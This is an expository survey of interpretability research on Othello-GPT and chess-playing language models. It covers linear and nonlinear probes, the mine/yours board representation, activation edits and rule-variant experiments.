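# Othello-GPT and other board-game models as tests for interpretability

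## Othello-GPT, a model trained on a game with known rules (2021–2022)

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that continues game records of Othello, a two-player board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves, without giving it a picture of the board or the rules, yet its internal numbers contained the positions of the discs. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it and its main follow-up in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* as "perhaps the most widely cited evidence" that language models form world models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and reached the same conclusion.

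In interpretability, a world model is a network's internal representation of the state of the process that produced the data. For a record of Othello moves, that state is the board position. In reinforcement learning, the term means a simulator that predicts the results of an action. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) note in *MetaOthello* that distinguishing the two senses removes part of the disagreement over whether networks have world models.

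### Surface statistics or a model of the world

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the one that actually followed. After enough repetitions, the network writes fluent text. It is much harder to establish what the network has learned in the process, and researchers disagreed about this around 2020.

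In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that no amount of such training could teach a system what language means. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents behind them, and those intents concern things outside the text. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It becomes very good at predicting their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

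Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the argument mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the kind of information programmers add to code when they write tests. If each expression's value is the same in every context, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent with finitely many checks. If values can depend on context, as a variable's value does, there are classes of languages for which no program can do this. They made no strong claim about how far the theorem applies to natural language.

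Both arguments are about meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) pointed out that, under Bender and Koller's definition, a translation system might have a rich internal model of the world, use it for every sentence, and still count as working without meaning, only because it built the model from text. One can therefore accept the octopus argument and still ask the empirical question of what such a system represents internally. The sceptical answer is "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that does not reflect the process that produced the sequence.

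The sceptics had evidence from BERT, an earlier language model. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, recount that BERT came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the answer options helped predict the correct answer. When they altered the data to remove this cue, BERT did little better than chance. A network with billions of weights can hold many such shortcuts, most of them invisible to people, so a good score alone is weak evidence about how the network produced it.

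*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey in which 51% of the 480 language researchers who answered the question agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also have access to images and other data. The theoretical debate has continued, and *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) argues that systems trained on form alone learn provably impoverished representations of what speakers intend.

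### Why a board game helps

Suppose a researcher claims to have found, inside a language model, a representation of the situation that a news article describes. Nobody can check the claim in detail, because nobody has the full situation written down. With a board game the full situation is available. Chawla and colleagues define a game of this type by three things: a starting board $B_0$, an update rule $U$ that turns a board and a move into the next board, and a validation rule $V$ that lists the legal moves on any board. Given a list of moves $m_1, m_2, \ldots$, a short program computes

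$$B_t = U(m_t, B_{t-1})$$

and then $V(B_t)$, the moves that are legal next. These two outputs are the ground truth, a correct answer that owes nothing to the network under study.

The most obvious advantage of known rules is exact labels. The program can compute the contents of all 64 squares after every move of millions of games, without human annotators or ambiguous cases. It can also label positions that never occurred. If one disc were flipped, the rules would determine which moves become legal and which become illegal, so a hypothesis about the network's internals yields a testable prediction.

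Researchers also control what the network learns from. They can generate games at random, withhold a whole family of openings, or change the rules, as Chawla and colleagues did when they trained networks on Othello variants in which trapped discs vanish instead of changing colour. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) includes a test set of random legal chess games that look nothing like human play. Known rules also help researchers find errors in the interpretability method as well as in the network. If a tool shows a white disc on a square where the rules put a black one, but the network still predicts correct moves, researchers have reason to suspect the tool.

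The idea of using a game this way came from work on chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, on 200,000 games. Each move was written as a starting square and a destination, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. This notation makes it possible to test whether the network keeps track of the board. When the input is the game so far followed by "f1", the next token should be a square that the piece on f1 can move to. If that piece is a bishop, the answer g1 suggests that the network has lost track of the type of piece, since bishops can't move sideways. The answer g2 suggests that it has lost track of the other pieces if a pawn of the same colour is already there.

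Toshniwal and colleagues tested the network this way in 1,000 positions, each between 51 and 100 moves into a game. Its top prediction was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could have moved. When they trained on only 15,000 games, the first figure fell to 74.0%. In a second version, they randomly included piece letters in the training records. They could then prompt the network with "N" alone and check whether it predicted a square with a movable knight on it. Its predicted square was correct 100% of the time for the type of piece that moved next and 99.6% of the time for other types.

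A network that answers like this behaves as if it kept track of the board. Toshniwal and colleagues did not look inside the network to see whether it did so, or in what form. Li and colleagues took up that question with a simpler game.

### Training on Othello

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the same colour, along a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line. The trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

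Li and colleagues use letters for rows and digits for columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first and can play C5, D6, E3 or F4. If Black plays C5, the white disc on D5 lies between the new disc and the black one on E5, so it turns black. White can then reply at C4, C6 or E6, but C6 is legal only because D5 has turned black. The game record contains only the token "C5" for Black's move, and D5 never appears in any record because the four centre squares are full from the start. To predict legal moves, a system must somehow account for changes of colour that are not in its input.

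Othello-GPT has 8 layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The tokens begin as random vectors, so the network starts with no information that C4 lies below B4, or even that there is a board. Li and colleagues trained one version, the synthetic model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained the other, the championship model, on four-fifths of about 140,000 games between human players, and kept the rest for validation. They trained both only to predict the next move in the record, not to win.

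On games outside the training set, the synthetic model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained copy of the network. The two trained models' datasets differed in content as well as size. Strong players leave most legal moves unplayed, so their games show less of what the rules permit.

Memorised games could in principle explain the low error rates, so Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5 from the training data. This cut a quarter of the game tree, the branching diagram of all possible games. A network trained on 20 million of the remaining games still made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time, and it could not have memorised sequences it had never received. Some test positions may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but memorisation would not explain the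 result even then, because the network receives only moves as input, not positions. The network might instead have relied on subtler correlations between moves, and tests of its outputs alone were unlikely to rule this out.

### Reading the board with probes

Each move enters the network as a vector of 512 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier moves, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position in the sequence separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the vector that runs through the layers the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each part reads this vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the move's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. After layer 8, a linear map converts the stream into a score for each of the 60 moves. The intermediate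 numbers are the network's activations, and if Othello-GPT represents the board, the board must be recoverable from them.

A probe is a separate classifier that tries to recover it. The network stays frozen. The researcher collects its activations at some layer, pairs them with the true board state from the rules, and trains the probe to predict the content of each square: black, white or empty. Li and colleagues used two kinds. For a stream vector $x$, the linear probe computes

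$$p_\theta(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

which is a weighted sum for each of the three answers, turned into probabilities. The nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between:

$$p_\theta(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. This extra step lets the probe detect combinations that no single weighted sum can express. As a control they trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. Their error rates, in per cent of squares, were these:

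| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
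| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on the random network do much better, because its activations still carry traces of the moves, and any square that appears in the move record is occupied. The colour of a disc is harder to recover because it depends on every capture since the disc was placed. Training the network did little to help the linear probes, whose error never fell below 20%. The nonlinear probes reached an error of 1.7% at layer 7 of the model trained on synthetic games, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the random network. Over 100 repetitions with different random seeds, the standard deviation of these figures never exceeded 0.1 percentage points.

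Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in an essentially nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) overturned this conclusion by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

The probe's 1.7% error rate does not by itself show that Othello-GPT computes the board. The activations contain information about the moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn to replay the game from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a check for this, which is to retrain the probe on scrambled labels that it can fit only by memorising. Nonlinear probes tend to do rather well on such tasks, which is a reason to distrust them. *Before the Choice* (2026) still lists a decoder that has learned to reconstruct the property among the possible explanations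 of a readable signal. The random-weights control addresses much of this worry for Othello-GPT, since the same kind of probe could not work out the board from an untrained network. But training might still put the move history in a form that is easier for a probe to replay, without the network ever computing the board.

The other worry, which would remain even with a perfect probe, is that information can be present in a network without affecting its output. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the network's task, and others in which erasing a property from the activations did not necessarily hurt performance much. Probe accuracy only measures a correlation between activations and the board. To find out whether the network uses the board information, researchers have to change that information in the activations and see whether the output changes.

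### Editing the board

Kenneth Li explains the experiment with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, a 2023 essay for general readers in The Gradient. A crow outside the window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves too. One of the friends then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position, which stands for the probe result. When a friend rearranges some of the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which makes it hard to deny that the crow consults the seeds. Li declines to say whether the crow "understands" the game, which keeps the experiment separate from Bender and Koller's question.

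The equivalent of moving the seeds is an intervention, a change to the activations while the network runs. Li and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They gave the network a partial game and let it compute up to a chosen layer. The probe for that layer read a board $B$ from the stream vector $x$ at the latest move.
2. They chose one square and wrote down a target board $B'$ that differs from $B$ only there.
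3. They measured the mismatch between the probe's output and $B'$ with the cross-entropy loss $L(x)$, which is large when the probe gives the target board a low probability, and moved $x$ in the direction that reduces it:

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x - \alpha\,\nabla_x L(x)$$

4. They put $x_{\mathrm{new}}$ back in place of $x$, let the next layer compute, and repeated the edit on its output, and so on up to the last layer.
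5. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on $B'$.

The gradient $\nabla_x L(x)$ points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. The intervention uses the same kind of update as ordinary probe training, but it adjusts the activations while holding the probe's weights $\theta$ fixed, instead of the reverse.

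The repetition in step 4 is necessary because the edit changes only the latest position in the sequence. The streams at earlier moves still reflect the original game, and attention in later layers brings that information back in. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at layer 5, but the probe at layer 6 showed the old colour again. After further edits at the following layers, the new colour stayed. Starting at layer 4, and so editing five layers, worked best. The earliest layers do not yet hold a reliable representation of the board, and an edit confined to the last layers leaves too little computation for the predicted moves to adjust.

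The position after Black's C5 shows how such an edit should change the legal moves. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. If the edit turns D5 back to white and changes nothing else, the legal replies become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No sequence of legal moves leads to this board, because C5 always captures D5, so a table of correlations between moves would have no entry for it.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 edits to positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 to positions that it cannot. For each edited board with $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves in that list plus the legal moves missing from it. Without the intervention, predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited boards in the reachable set and 2.59 in the unreachable set. With it, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Because the network's list is as long as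 the list of legal moves, each illegal move it includes leaves out a legal one, so any case with an error has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the reachable cases had no errors, and 0.06 means that at least 97% of the unreachable cases had none.

This is much stronger evidence than the probe results. If the network did not use its representation of the board, changing that representation would not have produced the right new moves. The success on unreachable boards is also hard to explain by the sequences in the training data. The edit is imprecise, however. It moves the activations in whatever direction changes the probe's answer and may also disturb the representation of other squares. Adding a penalty for such disturbance brought no clear improvement. Correct responses to single edits also do not guarantee that a network has learned the rules correctly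 for every position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later applied stricter tests and found failures in the championship model.

Li and colleagues also used the intervention to explain individual predictions. For a move to which the network gives probability $p_0$, they change the content of one square $s$, record the move's new probability $p_s$, and assign the square the value $p_0 - p_s$. They repeat this for every square and colour the board by value, producing what they call a latent saliency map. For the synthetic model, the high values fall on the discs that make the move legal, which are the opposing discs in the trapped line and the friendly disc at its far end. When a move captures along two lines at once, the maps understate the importance of the discs involved, because breaking one line leaves the move legal and hardly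 changes its probability.

The championship model's maps are more diffuse, with high values on many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since expert moves depend on the whole position. That is plausible, but this model's probes misclassify at least 9.4% of squares at every layer, and using less accurate probes to guide the edits could also blur the maps.

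## The board is stored as mine and yours (2023–2026)

Li and colleagues trained linear probes to tell black discs from white ones. The probes misread at least a fifth of the squares, so they concluded that Othello-GPT stores the board in a nonlinear form. In early 2023, Neel Nanda showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe trained with those labels reads the board almost perfectly.

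### Features as directions

The finding mattered beyond Othello because of the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks store each property they have worked out, called a feature, as a direction in the space of their activations. In its simplest form, the residual stream is a sum

$$x \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \ldots,$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed direction for one feature and $a_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. If this is right, a linear probe can read any feature the network has computed, and a researcher can change a feature by adding a multiple of its direction. The network's own layers can read it just as easily, since they begin by multiplying the stream by a matrix.

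Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample because edits guided by Li's nonlinear probes had changed the predicted moves correctly, suggesting that the network itself used a nonlinear code. Nanda writes that a confirmed counterexample would have made him notably more pessimistic about reverse-engineering networks. Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on simpler features that the network stored linearly, but Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

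Nanda found the answer by looking at single neurons. Some were active on every other move, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. One neuron in layer 5 responded on odd moves when D2 was white and E3 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. (Nanda counts columns from 0 and calls these squares D1 and E2.) Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D2 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds a disc of the player to move. The neuron also seemed to respond only when C1 was empty. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C1 a legal move.

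Nanda then trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Each was nearly perfect on its own player's turns. The probe for Black's turns also worked fairly well on White's turns once he swapped its "black" and "white" answers. He left out the first and last few moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier, but later experiments on whole games gave the same result.

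### Why the first linear probes failed

The opening from the previous section shows how black/white labels differ from mine/yours labels. After Black plays C5, the disc on D5 is black and White is to move, so the disc is "yours". Suppose White replies at E6, which captures the disc on E5. D5 is still black, but it is now "mine" because Black is to move. The disc on E5 has turned from black to white, but it was "yours" before the move and is still "yours" after it, because the player to move has also changed. Every move switches the mine/yours label of all the discs already on the board except the ones it captures.

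Let $s$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. For a given disc, let $m$ be $+1$ for mine and $-1$ for yours, and let $c$ be $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. Then

$$c = s \times m.$$

Suppose the network has one direction for $s$ and another for $m$. A linear probe for colour can only compute a weighted sum $as + bm + k$ and output "black" when the result is positive. The disc is black when $s$ and $m$ are equal, so the weights must satisfy $a + b + k > 0$ and $-a - b + k > 0$. Adding these gives $k > 0$. The disc is white when $s$ and $m$ differ, so the weights must also satisfy $a - b + k < 0$ and $-a + b + k < 0$. Adding these gives $k < 0$, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

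This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, a standard example of a function beyond the reach of any weighted sum. A hidden layer with two units is enough to solve it:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + m) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s - m) - 1.$$

The right-hand side is $2 - 1 = 1$ when $s$ and $m$ are equal and $0 - 1 = -1$ when they differ. Nanda suspected that Li's nonlinear probes had similarly learned to read two linear features and multiply them, which made the network's representation look more complicated than it was.

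The failed probes' accuracy of about 75% also fits this argument. "Empty" means the same under both sets of labels, so those probes could still identify empty squares. On average over a game, about half of the squares are occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 75% of the time.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a classifier that knew which player had placed each disc but ignored captures. The classifier got 80% of squares right and the linear black/white probe got only 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks captures. With mine/yours labels, a classifier with the same information got 81% and the linear probe got 99%, a difference that must come mostly from captures.

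### Editing the board by adding a vector

Nanda tested the idea more thoroughly with Andrew Lee and Wattenberg in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes at successive depths of Li's synthetic model. With mine/yours labels, accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest point to 99.6% near the end of the network. With black/white labels, it never exceeded 75.0%. The more powerful nonlinear probes peaked at 98.7% with black/white labels, slightly below the best linear probe with mine/yours labels. Always guessing the most common content of a square at that stage of the game gave 61.8%.

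They then repeated Li's editing experiment with a much simpler edit. The probe has a direction $v$ for each combination of square and label. To turn an opposing disc on D5 into a friendly one, they added the "mine" direction for D5 to the stream at every layer:

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. On a benchmark of 1,000 cases, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors against the edited board, compared with 0.12 for Li's gradient method and 2.72 without any edit.

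The new result is stronger evidence than the old one, even though the error rates are almost the same. Gradient descent can search all 512 dimensions for a change that produces the desired probe output, and it may push the activations into a state that the network never reaches by itself. Adding one fixed vector is much less likely to do this, so its success suggests that later layers use the same direction as the probe.

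Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had to edit enough layers before the model's predictions changed, possibly because later layers otherwise still had access to the original information. In Nanda's first trials, moves that an edit made legal tended to get less probability than moves that were already legal. An edit might raise a move's probability from about 0.002% to 2%, while ordinary legal moves had about 14%.

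### Does "linear" depend on the labels?

A probe can find only the categories that a researcher thinks to look for. Black and white seem obvious to anyone who looks at a board, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto networks. In hindsight, mine and yours suit the task better. Whichever side is playing, a move is legal if it traps "yours" between two of "mine". A network that worked with black and white would need two versions of this rule.

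They also ask whether "linear" describes the network or only the researcher's choice of labels. Their example is a network that calculates gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If one of its neurons holds the squared distance, the network represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, and it is unclear which description is the natural one. Othello has the same ambiguity because $c = s \times m$ implies $m = s \times c$. A network that stored the side to move and the colour as directions would look linear under black/white labels and nonlinear under mine/yours labels.

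The claim that Othello-GPT stores the board linearly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the labels. It is still a fact about the network, because a linear probe works with only one of the two simple sets of labels, and adding the corresponding directions to the network's activations changes its moves as predicted. The general hypothesis that networks represent features linearly is harder to test, because if researchers may redefine a feature whenever a linear probe fails, almost any code can be called linear with contrived enough labels. Othello-GPT supports the hypothesis because the labels that work are simple and follow from the rules. Nanda called the evidence moderate and thought it speculative to generalise from one small network to language models.

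### Smaller networks and other architectures

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks with between one and eight layers. Linear probes on the largest gave these accuracies, in per cent of squares:

| Layer | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
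| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read most of the board even in one-layer networks. To test whether the networks used this board information, Hazineh and colleagues gave a network one of two possible continuations of a game and changed its activations at one layer to match the board after the other. They then checked whether its scores for the next move became more like those for the other continuation.

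In the eight-layer network, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although probe accuracy was near its peak there. The edit also failed in the one-layer networks, but it worked in a network with four layers and one head. The failure in one-layer networks is not surprising, because they have no later layer to derive the legal moves from the board. It confirms Belinkov's point that a network may not use a property that a probe can read from it.

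Yuan and Søgaard trained seven larger language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With the full synthetic dataset, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello when they had few games to learn from.

To compare what two models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard recorded their final-layer activations on the same games, fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and measured how well the mapped activations matched. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 across pairs of models. They used this method instead of board probes, which they distrust because a probe may pick up spurious correlations.

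They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It suggests that different architectures arrive at similar activations, but the comparison never checks either model against the true board. Two models that read the same moves could agree because both record the moves. The models in these comparisons had trained on only 20,000 games. When those games were synthetic, the models' top predictions were still illegal 27% to 38% of the time, so they can't have shared an accurate model of the rules. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a square's closest match among the models' move vectors was often an adjacent square. This indicates that the models learn the layout of the board, but not that they track where the discs are.

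### Separating the square from its contents

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares. Nothing in this list indicates that "D5 is mine" and "D5 is empty" concern the same square, or that "D5 is mine" and "E6 is mine" concern the same player. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that builds these relations in. It learns one vector $r_q$ for each square $q$ and one vector $f_d$ for each label $d$. It also learns a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix $B$, and it scores each combination as

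$$r_q^{\top} B f_d.$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. To test whether the 192 directions are just easy to compress, Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probe to the same size with a standard method that doesn't use information about squares and labels. The linear probe's accuracy dropped to 85%. Edits based on the new probe changed the predicted moves almost without error, even when they altered several squares at once.

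The vectors for squares also reflect the shape of the board, although the probe never receives the squares' coordinates. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares account for 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations that encoded the same boards with random vectors, these distances accounted for 24%. Some of the geometry therefore comes from how Othello positions are distributed, and the rest from the network.

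Lee and colleagues show that the linear directions share a structure that isn't visible in a plain list of them. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself separates squares from labels in this way. They also cite features in language models that don't fit single directions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, decoded the board again with these probes and then probed for the rules of the game. Linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing, and moving out of turn. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses the directions these probes found.

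### Changing the rules and scrambling the moves

All of these experiments used one game with one set of names for the moves. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues varied both. They trained eight-layer networks on single games and on equal mixtures of two games, using ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the game departs from Classic when a line of three or more is trapped.
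- In DelFlank, a move is legal next to any friendly disc, and trapped discs disappear from the board.
- Iago has the same rules as Classic, but a fixed scrambling assigns a different token to each square.

Linear mine/yours probes worked for every game. Chawla and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network trained on two games keeps two separate boards or uses the same directions for both. They trained a probe for each game on the same mixed network and compared the directions. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank, it was about 0.67. Editing the board in one game with the probe trained on the other worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, so the two games share a representation that the network uses.

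The probe directions of Classic and Iago had a similarity of 0.03, no higher than that of random vectors. But two sets of directions can have the same arrangement and differ only by a rotation. Chawla and colleagues therefore looked, at each layer, for the rotation that best aligned one set with the other. After the rotation, the similarity was 0.98.

A rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even unrelated sets of vectors closer together. For randomised probes, the best rotation gave 0.68. The rise from 0.03 to 0.98 therefore somewhat overstates the finding, but 0.98 is still far above the randomised baseline.

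In a separate test, Chawla and colleagues used the activations instead of the probes. They fitted a single rotation for all layers on one set of games and tested it on others. They gave the network a game in Classic tokens, rotated its activations at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, whichever layer from 1 to 7 they chose. This is better evidence than the similarity score because the later layers had to compute with the rotated activations. It shows that the representation of the board does not depend on the names of the moves.

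Sharing one representation is difficult when the rules conflict, because the same list of moves can be legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. In the mixed network, the directions for a square differed between the two games roughly in proportion to how often the square's contents differed. Components in layers 4 and 5 carried a signal for which game was in progress. Chawla and colleagues changed this signal on move lists that fitted both games, then measured the probability on moves that were legal in only one. Classic's share of that probability was 0.48 before the change, 0.68 when they pushed the signal towards Classic, and 0.01 when they pushed it towards NoMidFlip.

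With DelFlank, by contrast, probes in layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%, on longer move lists that were legal in both games. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal Classic games at move 10, so tracking both boards at once would have had almost no benefit.

Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, with a single architecture, so they can't say how much these figures would vary between training runs. In their games, two players alternate under identical rules, and this symmetry makes mine and yours convenient labels. The experiments don't show which labels a network would use if the two sides followed different rules.

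## Chess models, and tests of whether the learned rules are sound (2024–2026)

The editing experiments worked on the synthetic Othello model, which had trained on millions of random games. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got poor results when they tried the same techniques on the championship model, which had trained on games between people. This left open whether a network forms a usable world model only when it learns from a huge set of random games.

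The championship model had also seen far fewer games, and Karvonen suspected this was the real problem. He switched to chess because people have played billions of recorded games online, and he took 16 million games from the Lichess website, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello set.

### Sixteen million human games

Karvonen trained one network with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and another with 16 layers and 50 million. Both read games as text in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time and the smaller one's 99.6%. The larger network won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. It was not replaying games from memory, since all 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

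A linear probe classified each square into one of 13 classes, either empty or one of six piece types belonging to either side. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's turns and Black's turns, following the mine/yours finding. The best probes got 99.6% of squares right in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% in copies with random weights. Accuracy peaked at layer 12 of 16 in the larger network and layer 6 of 8 in the smaller one.

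A model therefore doesn't need to be trained on random games for the board to be readable from it. It is less certain that the small number of games explains the championship model's weakness, because chess differs from Othello in ways that make the board easier to track. A chess move usually changes only two squares, while an Othello move can turn over many discs, and chess notation such as "Nf3" includes the type of piece that moved.

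An accuracy of 99.6% per square also sounds better than it is. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of boards with all 64 squares right would be

$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77,$$

and for the smaller network $0.991^{64} \approx 0.56$. Errors probably cluster, since a probe that puts a knight one square away from its true position gets two squares wrong at once. Clustering leaves more boards free of errors, but the average is still $64 \times 0.004 \approx 0.26$ wrong squares per board.

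Empty squares raise the score further, because at least half the board is always empty. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained their own networks on the same Lichess games. Their probe got 97.0% of all squares right, but only 91.8% of the squares that held a piece or were predicted to hold one. *Chess-World-Model* avoids both problems by counting a prediction as correct only if all 64 squares and 11 other labels, such as castling rights, are right. Its networks are trained directly on board states, so it measures what an architecture can learn rather than what next-move training produces. On human games, scores had largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, but on random games of the same length, the architectures' scores still differed at 43 million.

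### Deleting a piece, adding skill

To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, Karvonen had it generate a move, such as pawn from c2 to c3. He then deleted that pawn from the true board and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream, without changing the input text. He sampled five new moves and checked whether they were legal on the edited board.

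Across 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal on the edited board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The score without the edit is low because the network often moves the deleted piece. An edit that only discouraged the network from moving this piece would also raise the score, since most other moves stay legal. But legality on the original board fell to 85.4%, so at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only on the edited board. In Karvonen's example, a queen moves to the square that the pawn had occupied, which suggests that the network treated the square as empty. However, in the c2 example, the edit also made the other pawns less distinct in the probes' output.

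In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games and deleted pieces in the same way as Karvonen. On average, the edits raised the probability the network gave to moves legal on the edited board from 41.0% to 88.8%. They also tested a random vector of the same length, a control that Karvonen's experiment lacked. It left the network's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

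Davis and colleagues also edited several squares at once. After White's pawn moves to e4 and Black's to d5, the network assigned 75.8% of its probability to capturing the black pawn. They edited the activations to move that pawn back to d7 and advance the one on e7 to e5, where it blocks White's pawn. The network then assigned 76% to moving White's d2 pawn and almost none to moving the blocked pawn.

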